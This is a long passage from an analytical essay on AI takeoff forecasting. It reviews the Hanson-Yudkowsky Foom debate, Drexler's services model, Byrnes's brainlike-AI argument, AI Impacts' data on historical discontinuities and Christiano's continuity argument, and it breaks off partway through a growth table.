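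Whether specialists outperform a generalist also depends on how reliably they hand work to each other. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a generalist completes each with a probability of 97 per cent, while a different specialist for each step manages 99. The generalist completes the whole project 74 per cent of the time. The specialists must also pass the work on nine times without losing anything important. They complete the project 83 per cent of the time if each hand-off succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but only 69 per cent of the time if each succeeds 97 per cent of the time. This resembles the make-or-buy choice, except that it depends on the quality of the interfaces rather than the contracts.

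The blogger Peter McCluskey, also quoted by Hanson, considered a project to cure cancer. Under Drexler's approach, people would divide the project into narrower goals and check that each was acceptable. McCluskey guessed that these checks might delay a cure by hours or months compared with using a general agent, and he found the incentive to skip them unsettling.

Buyers often want one worker who takes responsibility for a result. An employee with an expense claim doesn't want to choose between a receipt reader, an email searcher and a form filler. Drexler can answer that a coordinating service would choose for them. In the subtitle of a 2025 post in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, he describes being a generalist as "a specialized role". But a coordinator must understand each field well enough to state the task properly and notice a bad answer, so one that made good use of the specialists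 would already have much of the breadth of a general system.

### General and specialist systems since 2019

In 2019, Drexler thought that services as different as translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer hacking would, or easily could, run on substantially distinct systems. He found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalize across all human knowledge. Within a few years, general language models were translating, summarizing, writing software and answering medical questions. Drexler has since acknowledged that he had envisioned specialized systems and that language models developed differently. For work that is mostly reading and writing, the critics who expected one general system made the better forecast.

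Specialized systems have lasted longer in work that has little to do with language, such as predicting protein structures, playing chess and controlling robot arms. Much of what a model learns from the internet is of little use for these tasks. In chess and protein folding, success is also easy to measure, so developers can concentrate their training on one target. In the formula above, *c* is high among office tasks and low between office work and protein folding. A general model can also call on a specialized program as a tool, so the user deals with one system even though the abilities remain in separate ones.

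Specialization has also appeared inside general models. Drexler describes a translation system from 2017 that chose, for each fragment of a sentence, a few small networks from a pool of thousands. The networks had the same design and nobody assigned them subjects, but during training they came to specialize in peculiar features of grammar and meaning. He saw this as evidence that broad tasks lead to a division of labour, but it is equally good evidence that this division can take place inside one product.

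Many developers now sell models in several sizes and send easy work to the cheaper ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, for instance, its chat product automatically chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned at length. Such choices depend largely on difficulty, and the cheaper model is usually a weaker generalist rather than an expert in another subject. Routing of this kind resembles a market in services, but it doesn't divide knowledge by subject as a hospital does between surgeons and pharmacists.

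### Whether many copies are one system

Other products run many copies of a model at once. One copy may plan a research project and give parts of it to others, which search separately and return their results. If a developer runs a million copies, it is unclear whether they count as one AI system or a million.

Whether many copies of a model count as one system depends on the purpose of counting. For the claim that one system holds all the abilities, the relevant unit is the trained model, because every copy of a general model has the same abilities, even if it is only used to answer questions about train tickets. A developer that controlled a million copies would therefore have the breadth that the package claim describes. It could move them from customer service to chip design in a day, which the owner of a million specialized programs could not do because a ticket program cannot design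 chips.

Whether AI acts as a single agent depends more on the copies' instructions and communications. Two copies may negotiate against each other on behalf of a buyer and a seller. Copies may also have different records of past work and no means of exchanging messages. Drexler argues that it is not useful to describe a system of competing services as one agent, even if each service is an agent. The same reasoning applies to copies with opposed tasks, but less well to copies that one owner has given the same goal.

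Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss 20 per cent of the errors in a design, only 0.8 per cent of the errors will get past all three. If the reviewers are copies that miss the same errors, 20 per cent will. Drexler relies on independent systems to check one another, and he expects developers to produce them by training the same basic designs on different data for different purposes. A market in which most services are thin layers over a few general models would have much less of this independence, even if it offered many products.

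### Whether one project would have it alone

A general model could have nearly all the abilities without giving its developer a lead, because rivals may have similar models. Several companies had similar general models by late 2026. For example, the OSWorld 2.0 scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are not strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that either company is years behind the other.

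Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have at times been close behind the leading companies. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and reported that it performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming. Once a model's weights are public, any firm with enough computers can run as many copies as it likes, and the original developer cannot take them back.

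Such comparisons could understate a company's lead. They cover only models that developers have released or described, and a company could keep a much better one for its own research. Followers also learn from the leader's products, for example by training on the answers those products give, so they might fall further behind if the leader stopped selling access. Scores near the top of a test also hide differences between models.

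A lead of a few months becomes a larger advantage if progress speeds up. Drexler accepts that this could happen even if AI consists of many specialized services. He writes that many competing groups could coexist with automated research, but if that research depended on private tools that improved rapidly, wide gaps could open and leave a single leader with the strongest capabilities.

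## One great insight or many small ones

A developer could also pull far ahead by discovering something that its rivals don't know. If one discovery about how to build minds improved nearly every kind of thinking, it could give an AI many abilities at once and put its developer ahead. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether such discoveries exist, first on Overcoming Bias in 2008 and then in person in 2011. MIRI published the exchanges as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a rapid rise in the ability of a single AI.

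### How large the missing insights are

The 2011 debate took place at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He adds that this probably means little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

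Hanson thought the main question was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Architecture is the general design of a mind, which a better way of learning any game would improve. It is distinct from content, which is what the mind knows, such as a chess opening.

Hanson then described what a local takeoff would require. A team finds a powerful insight and builds an AI around it. The AI finds further insights faster than all the other teams combined, and rebuilds itself to use each one. Eventually it learns so well that it can start with almost no knowledge and, after a few weeks, know more than the rest of the world put together. Hanson excluded the general advantages of computers over brains, such as speed and editable code, because every team would have them.

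In the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from a superhuman one, and that only one or two might be very important. Hanson expected many insights of small scope and a few of large scope. The total amount of progress doesn't show which of them is right, because a thousand improvements of 1 per cent each multiply efficiency by about 21,000, and so do ten improvements that each multiply it by 2.7. But a team that kept one improvement to itself would be 1 per cent ahead in the first case and 170 per cent ahead in the second.

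Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having become radically more productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

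Yudkowsky replied that human brains took over the world while Engelbart did not, and he attributed the difference to how quickly each one's output fed back into itself. Engelbart's staff got better tools each year, but their brains stayed the same. His failure is therefore good evidence about tools that improve one another, but weaker evidence about a mind that can redesign itself.

### Yudkowsky's evidence

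One of Yudkowsky's six reasons to expect powerful insights was the common factor in human IQ scores. If something general drives many mental abilities, a designer might find and improve it. Hanson answered that the correlation could come from people with different talents marrying one another, from abilities that complement each other, or from some resource in brain chemistry. He saw little reason to think that people with high IQs have an architectural feature that others lack. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a later book in which Hanson suggested that many separate modules contribute to each task, much as Thomson had proposed.

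Hanson's answer removes the evidence that clever people's minds have a special design, but one of his alternative explanations is not very reassuring, because a single resource that improved every ability would be extremely useful to an engineer even if it involved no new architecture.

Yudkowsky also pointed to the many known errors in human reasoning, which suggest that our design leaves plenty of room for improvement. Hanson replied that any mind has to give up some accuracy to save time and resources, and that it isn't clear how much people's biases hurt them in real decisions. He later added that many biases help people deal with a complicated social life. Cheaper computing would make minds more reliable, he argued, but that wouldn't be a new insight into architecture. The errors show that better minds are possible, but they don't show that one change would correct most of them.

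Yudkowsky also cited the invention of science, because a general method of inquiry brought progress in many fields. Hanson thought people had probably tried similar methods many times before, but in communities too small to sustain them. Science needed more people and better communication, but no change in human brains. The example also suggests that a powerful general method can spread, since scientists published their results and other countries could adopt their methods.

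Finally, Yudkowsky observed that researchers who aimed at general intelligence concentrated on architecture and shared little content. Hanson answered that these researchers were a small community, while the vast majority of the field collected and applied small insights. He added that academia discouraged the large projects needed to combine a lot of content, since it is hard to publish a small change to a big project. This was Yudkowsky's weakest evidence, because what researchers choose to work on is better evidence of what they expect than of how minds work.

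### Hanson's evidence

Hanson drew his main argument against powerful insights from economics. He wrote that research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that the few improvements with wide scope usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly all mental tasks, so an insight that improved all of it would have exceptionally wide scope and should be exceptionally rare. The best reply is that a learning method can have wide scope without containing any knowledge of the tasks it will be used for. The same method can learn to recognise speech or predict the weather, depending on the data.

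He also cited the experience of older AI researchers, who found that proposals for new architectures almost always rearranged old ones. But a rearrangement can be powerful. The Transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, relies on attention, a technique researchers were already using. Its inventors built it mainly around attention and dropped other parts of the usual design.

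Another argument concerned Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Doug Lenat. Yudkowsky respected its architecture more than that of any other AI system. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of content, since the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. But Lenat acted on this conclusion by building a vast store of knowledge called Cyc, and Cyc still did not learn fast, as Hanson conceded in 2011.

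Hanson also argued that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods at a larger scale. Recent successes, such as Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, also combined many small contributions. But hardware and insight are hard to separate, because a better design can get more out of each additional computer.

In his later book, Hanson expanded the list to fifteen arguments and wrote that the local explosion looked "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". He denied, for instance, that most economic progress comes from basic research or that most research progress comes from a few geniuses. A commenter complained that the studies he cited supported such strong claims much less well than he implied, and Muehlhauser, who had posted the passage, agreed.

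### Why humans left chimpanzees behind

Hanson's remaining argument, about early humans, starts from the same facts as Yudkowsky's two arguments about chimpanzees. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor several million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Humans have since come to dominate their relatives, and a chimpanzee cannot work as a scientist even in a society that already has science. Yudkowsky inferred that a fairly small change in brain design can produce an enormous gain in general ability.

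Hanson explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees by culture. Chimpanzees pass on some customs, but not enough for them to build up. Language made human culture more precise and easier to carry from place to place, and free hands and wider ranges gave humans more use for it. He argued that culture brings only minor benefits until it passes a threshold, so no large difference in brains is needed to explain the gap.

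A simple model shows how a threshold could work. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction *f* of the techniques it inherits, invents one by luck, and also invents more in proportion *g* to the techniques it already has. If a generation starts with *S* techniques, the next one has

(*f* + *g*) × *S* + 1

If *g* is 0.05, a species that keeps 90 per cent of its techniques will settle at 20, where it forgets as many as it invents. A species that keeps 96 per cent will never settle, because *f* + *g* is greater than 1. A modest difference in memory can therefore determine whether a species gets stuck or can keep improving indefinitely.

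In a model like this, we can infer very little about the size of the difference between the brains from the size of the eventual gap, which supports Hanson. But the model also supports much of Yudkowsky's argument, since a small change to the brain still has enormous consequences.

Culture cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers have taught several chimpanzees to use signs or symbols, but none has learned to hold anything like an adult conversation. Hanson pointed out that people with low IQs can't work at the top levels of society either, although nobody thinks they have a different architecture. He argued that chimpanzees fail at simple jobs because they refuse to take orders, noting that humans have domesticated very few species. Even if he is right, that doesn't explain why cooperative chimpanzees learn so little grammar.

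The relevant difference between humans and chimpanzees may be brain size more than brain design. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky gave this little weight in the debate, because he thought most of the difference was almost certainly in the algorithms. Size has become a more plausible explanation since then, because larger neural networks have turned out to be better at many tasks. If size was the main cause, AI could gain general ability from a lot more computing power. Computing power costs money, and rivals can usually see when someone is buying it.

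### Whether a threshold is a sudden gain

Hanson accepts that history contains abrupt changes. In a reply to two MIRI researchers, reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, he described the acceleration of human power as "lumpy" and concentrated in a few transitions, from primates to humans, then to farming, then to industry.

But the rate of growth is what changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose both species in the model have 20 techniques when one of them begins to remember 96 per cent. After ten generations it has about 33 techniques, after a hundred about 225, and after a thousand about 2.5 million. With generations of 25 years, the stock would take 250 years to grow by roughly two thirds. This fits Hanson's remaining argument, that whatever first appeared in humans did not immediately let them support a larger population and only made their capacity to do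 so grow faster. He thinks the same was true of farming and industry, and that any improvement in brain architecture must therefore have worked mainly by helping innovations spread.

The slow start is less reassuring for AI, because nothing in Hanson's account of culture rules out AI systems passing their discoveries to a new generation every day, or even every hour. A thousand generations would take less than three years at one a day and about six weeks at one an hour.

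Hanson uses a different argument to deny that such a takeoff would be local. Chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor trade with them, so they gained nothing from humans getting culture first. The neighbours of early farmers and industrialists could do both, and they gained a lot despite starting late. Competing AI companies are much more like neighbouring countries than separate species, because they hire each other's staff, read the same papers and study each other's products. The comparison would fail if one company's AI kept its discoveries private and used them only to make further discoveries.

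AI systems also differ from early humans in starting with much of human culture, because developers train them on it. But many lack a good way to add to it. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so what one copy worked out was lost to the others unless somebody wrote it down. If better memory allowed millions of copies to pool what they learned, AI might cross a threshold of its own. That is speculative, but more specific than the possibility of a general insight into thinking.

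### What happened after the debate

Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. Lenat's staff entered common knowledge by hand as logical statements, such as that a particular person works as an engineer, and the project eventually claimed to have 25 million of them. In 2008 Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its contents if knowledge was nearly as important as Lenat thought. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge of the world. He argued that if someone replaced all its English words with random strings, very little would be left, whereas a chess program would play just as well after the same change. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Cyc might have too little content, or content in the wrong format. Language models later learned from ordinary text without needing Cyc.

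Cyc's attempt to write knowledge down by hand failed, but knowledge itself has turned out to matter a great deal. Language models train on a large share of everything people have written. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data, though he bases this on experience and offers no detailed evidence. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, which surpassed centuries of accumulated human expertise at Go without studying any human games. Hanson considered this very weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to manage without much knowledge. Go is also unusual in that a program can play itself millions of times and always find out who won.

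Hanson did better on computing power. Yudkowsky guessed in the debate that a mind as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. AI progress since 2012 has instead depended on enormous increases in computing. His defenders reply that training a model takes far more computing than running it, and that researchers in 2008 might have made much more progress on the hardware of the time if they had had today's papers. Nobody can test the second claim, but the language models that fit on a laptop remain much weaker than the largest ones.

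Yudkowsky also expected AI projects to have such different designs that they could hardly share improvements, so each project's gains would stay local. Hanson predicted that designs would converge, as they had in other technologies. Designs did converge, and an improvement to the Transformer can now help with speech, images and text. Combining what two separately trained networks have learned is still hard, but developers seldom need to, because they can copy methods, data or sometimes a whole model.

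Yudkowsky says AI has nevertheless developed further in his direction than he had argued. Simple architectures turned out to generalise across many fields as developers added computing power, and he says Hanson did not think something like GPT-3 should exist. Yudkowsky remembers arguing that humans design cars without a special part of the brain for it, although a reader who searched the published debate could not find the example. His general point is fair, because someone who expected AI to need separate engineering for each skill would have been surprised by GPT-3.

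Yudkowsky's second conclusion favours his opponents. Because scaling works so well, he can now imagine AI reaching or passing the human level without improving itself, and staying there for a while before any intelligence explosion. In his original scenario, great ability and sudden takeoff came together.

### Counting the insights behind language models

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the number of insights depends on how much computing power developers use. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had reduced the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of the savings, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations reduced the computing needed by less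 than a factor of 2, and their savings overlapped. In one comparison, multiplying the separate savings predicted a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together achieved only 7.9.

Two changes behaved differently, because they save more as models grow. One is the switch to the Transformer from an older kind of network called an LSTM, which processes a text one piece at a time. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern Transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The other is a correction made in 2022 to the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both to the scale of 2023:

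| Source of the saving | Factor by 2023 | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

These figures seem to support Yudkowsky, since one new design accounts for nearly three quarters of the progress. But they depend on a long extrapolation from scaling experiments whose largest model had only 29 million parameters. They also cover a limited list of innovations and stop in 2023.

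Even if the figures are right, the most important recent insight in AI, the Transformer, did not produce anything like a local takeoff. The insight was large, but researchers at Google published it in 2017, and many rival companies adopted it and benefited. Its advantage over the LSTM then grew gradually as developers spent more on computing, so a small team that had kept the design secret would have gained relatively little from it.

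*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats such dependence on scale as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future. A forecaster who attributes the savings to a steady stream of new ideas will expect them to continue even if spending on computing levels off, but they might not continue if they came from a single idea and more computing.

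Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists about six landmark discoveries on the way to modern language models, from the first neural networks in the 1950s to models that reason at length in 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a hundred little things, while some outsiders attribute it mostly to more computing power. Both could be right, since making one simple idea work at a new scale may take hundreds of small engineering fixes.

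Yudkowsky better anticipated how general a simple learning method could be, while Hanson better anticipated that progress would take a great deal of content and computing and that improvements would spread between competitors. On the package claim, the record so far supports the idea that one system would have a broad range of capabilities much more than the idea that one project would have a lead over the others.

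### A paradigm nobody has found yet

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the human brain, thinks the record of language models may not apply to later kinds of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different kind of AI will. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.

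His evidence that it exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, made of about 100 million repeating units, that starts out knowing very little. The instructions for building a brain must fit in the genome, which is fairly small. Yet people with that same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. A person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without anyone running a research project to adapt the human brain to it.

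Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to look irrelevant until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. He guesses that closing this gap will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and fifteen people could complete even the upper figure in two years. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes also expects training to need so little computing power that a single gaming graphics card might be enough, though he thinks researchers would use more. He thinks the takeoff would be sudden even if the AI never improved itself, and that it might happen before the developers had released a product.

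The gap is so short because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models acquire human abilities quickly by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks imitation takes them little further than existing human knowledge. A brainlike AI would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, which started from random play. He argues that getting such a system to the level of a skilled human took a great deal of research, and getting it far beyond that level took very little more.

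Byrnes considers an objection he associates with Christiano, that someone would already have found such a valuable method. He concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize, though its solution might still turn out to be elegant.

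Wheeled suitcases are a poor comparison because no one was spending billions of dollars a year trying to invent them. The Riemann hypothesis is a better one, but it shows only that a discovery can take a long time. Similarly, the objection is a reason to think a breakthrough is less likely in any particular year, but not that progress would be slow after one occurred.

In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt addresses that second stage. He expects researchers to have a weaker version of the new method before a complete one, and to combine it with language models, which would make the transition smoother. They would probably get it to work first on very large computers. He argues that someone would have used a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He adds that the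 core of a modern language model would fit in a guide of about 30 pages, yet took many years to develop. He estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play.

Another commenter argued from evolution, which keeps a change only if it helps at once. If the brain depends on twenty innovations, for example, each must have been useful when it appeared, so an AI with half of them should do something impressive. Someone replied that when engineers copy a finished steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until they add the last piece. Byrnes answered that an AI with only some of the pieces would do nothing that language models could not already do, so nobody would see it as a warning. His answer could be right, but it depends on his guess that the last few pieces are easy to find.

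Byrnes returned to the question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), where he tried to show that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given method can do. He estimates that better learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times more efficient since the arrival of the Transformer. For example, training a model to match GPT-2 now costs about $73, down from about $43,000 for GPT-2 itself in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the machines, and 8 from better data. He argues that a brainlike AI would not depend on such data and that experiments on it would be cheap, so its developers could reach the limit of their method much sooner.

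He admits that he has no experience training language models and that the analogy is weak evidence. He also treats the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and to reason as a separate category of progress, which is important but hard to measure as efficiency. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that it belongs with the gains in efficiency, because a small model with this training can match a larger one without it. If the commenter is right, researchers were still finding major improvements several years after the Transformer, and a new paradigm might also take years to mature.

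Much also depends on whether language models will stall. Byrnes asserts that they will but doesn't argue for it. His test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. By 2026, models could do 16-hour tasks about half the time, which is far short of passing that test but well beyond what GPT-4 could do. If models keep improving, a new paradigm would arrive in a world that already had very capable AI, and its first version would have to surpass those systems to give anyone a lead.

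Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 leading AI chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks and get there before any larger group. He gives about a 10 per cent chance that a sudden advance, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, will come before AI can fully automate AI research. These are personal judgments, but they show that someone can take the possibility of a great insight seriously and still doubt that it would let a small team overtake everyone else.

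## Sudden jumps and fast steady progress

Greenblatt describes the size of a sudden advance in years of ordinary progress, and researchers who study past technologies measure jumps the same way. Fast, steady progress might produce the same machines as soon as a jump would, but rivals would usually have something nearly as good.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, defines a discontinuity by how much earlier an advance came than the previous trend suggested. If progress had been running at *r* units a year, and a new record beats the old one by *G* units after *t* years, the size of the discontinuity in years is

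*G* / *r* − *t*

Suppose a measure had been growing by 2 a year until it reached 600 five years ago, and it is now at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is 10 to 100 years and large if it is more. It calls one "robust" if, in its judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record lies well outside any plausible continuation.

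The result depends on the shape of the earlier trend. If the measure had been growing by 1 per cent a year, getting from 600 to 800 would have taken about 29 years, and the same record would be a discontinuity of only 24 years. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against steady exponential growth in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But warship size had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a definite date, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. A forecaster who expects AI progress to accelerate will therefore find fewer jumps in the same data than one who expects a straight line.

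### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts began with inventions that sounded like sudden jumps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and then looked for measures with enough historical data. It ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred. Many of these jumps may mean little because the earlier data were sparse or noisy. Twelve trends had a large and robust jump, and ten events produced all of those jumps.

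One of the ten was the atomic bomb. Katja Grace reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace notes that fission was a new physical phenomenon, that a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. By the time scientists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. Despite the jump in power, nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosions cheaper.

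The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of about 350 years of progress in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean, although aircraft had been improving gradually since 1903. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that record-breaking liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no aircraft could compete for the record until it had a range of about 1,600 miles, and by then aircraft were much faster than ships.

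Intercontinental missiles broke a similar record in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to succeed was bound to beat aircraft by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone tracking the rise in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. Steady progress in one measure can therefore make a sudden jump in another predictable.

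AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often technologies in general make them. It found large, robust jumps at a rate of about one per thousand years of each trend. If AI were typical of these trends, the chance of such a jump in any given decade would be about 1 per cent. The rate also depends on what people measure. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps worth more than ten years of progress per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7. Jumps seem to be more common in features that people want only incidentally than in overall performance.

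Grace also found that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed fairly sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a jump of more than ten years. The best chess programs improved so smoothly that a point a few years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current era of AI, was also only a few years ahead of its trend, though the contest had a very short history.

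### Citations as a test of lumpiness

When Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress comes in large lumps, Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate of the usual size of earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test that uses citations instead of dramatic events. Researchers cite important papers more than minor ones, so if progress in a field is unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. A paper in *Science* had reported that most fields follow the same curve once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine learning to follow that curve too, but he did not run the comparison.

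He later noticed a possible weakness in the test. Citations might depend on a discovery's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the best paper of the year gets 1,000 citations, the second best 500 and the third best 333, whether the best is slightly or a hundred times better than the others. The curve would then look the same in every field, however lumpy the field's progress. Hanson thought this unlikely but suggested that the value of patents might be a more direct measure.

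A reader objected that many small advances went into the first nuclear bomb. None of them alone produced any explosive yield, but together they raised the yield from zero to about 22 kilotons. Citations might reflect a series of modest papers but not the jump that followed.

The *Science* paper also suggests that papers attract citations partly because they already have many. This could produce much the same curve in every field, so finding that curve in machine learning would be weak evidence against lumpiness. The test also misses discoveries that a company keeps secret, which are the most likely to give it a lead.

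### Arguments for a jump near AGI

Even if jumps are rare in general, AI might be an exception. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in 2018, AI Impacts reviews eleven reasons to think so and finds none convincing, though it considers the question open. One reason is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, as discussed above. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. Another is that AI will improve itself, to which it replies that feedback loops are common but rarely come to dominate the world.

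One argument for a sudden jump is that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so the developer of the first AGI could soon run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of nearly all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines in a day, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse, so copying can amplify an earlier jump but can't create one.

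Others argue from biology that if brain size explains why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees, a modest increase in computing might bring an enormous gain in ability. AI Impacts answers that if additional hardware helped that much, developers would already be using a great deal of it well before they reached AGI. A jump would require additional hardware to become that useful suddenly.

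New technologies also sometimes start high on some measure. The first aeroplane, for example, was about 40 feet wide; aeroplanes did not start at the width of a bird and grow gradually. AI Impacts expects this to happen only on unimportant measures. If the first AGI had some new ability valuable enough to transform the economy, people would already have been pursuing the same benefit by other means, and there would be a record of their progress. AI Impacts accepts that AlphaZero may have been a jump in playing several games with one system, but says it has not checked how hard anyone had tried to do that before.

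The argument from uneven skills is related to the point that a system's weakest ability can hold back the rest. Suppose regulators don't allow self-driving cars on the road until they are safe in every situation. By then the cars might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, and cycling would suddenly become safer. AI Impacts replies that people can often use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But it admits that people can't use some strengths this way. For example, a driver who is still steering can't benefit from a computer's reaction time.

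The last group of arguments holds that a small improvement can matter a great deal if it crosses a threshold. For example, an AI that becomes slightly better than people may suddenly take over their work. AI Impacts replies that people vary in skill and that machines will overtake them at different tasks at different times. Similarly, a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. Here AI Impacts gives an economic reply. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful when its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers will then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed may jump, but value for money need not, because the new gun also costs much more. This argument assumes that manufacturers know about the threshold in advance, so it works less well for a discovery like fission, whose value became clear only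 late.

Several of these replies depend on jumps being very rare in other technologies. Grace's 2020 findings weaken those replies a little, because she concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?*, which introduced the list, adds that AI could take over the world without any jump, although this seems less likely.

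### Christiano's continuity argument

Christiano's case for gradual progress rests on the claim that someone will build a slightly worse AGI before the full one. The claim is strongest for crowded fields. In an online debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano said that things are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them. A large company can leap ahead of a lone programmer by taking up his hobby, and Christiano thought something like this might explain DeepMind's sudden success at Go. He estimated that about $10 billion a year was going into AI research in 2021, and perhaps ten times as much into hardware research. He expected that by the time AI was transforming the world, the total would be more like trillions and there would be few cheap ways to get far ahead. In another session of the debate, he said that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot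 of work, especially in large industries such as semiconductors.

His economic test looks for a four-year doubling of world output, or growth of about 19 per cent a year, before the first one-year doubling. A simple model shows what the test measures. Suppose that people produce 100 units a year, growing by 3 per cent annually, and that AI produces 1 unit, doubling every year:

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the previous year |
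|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 2 | 105 | 4% |
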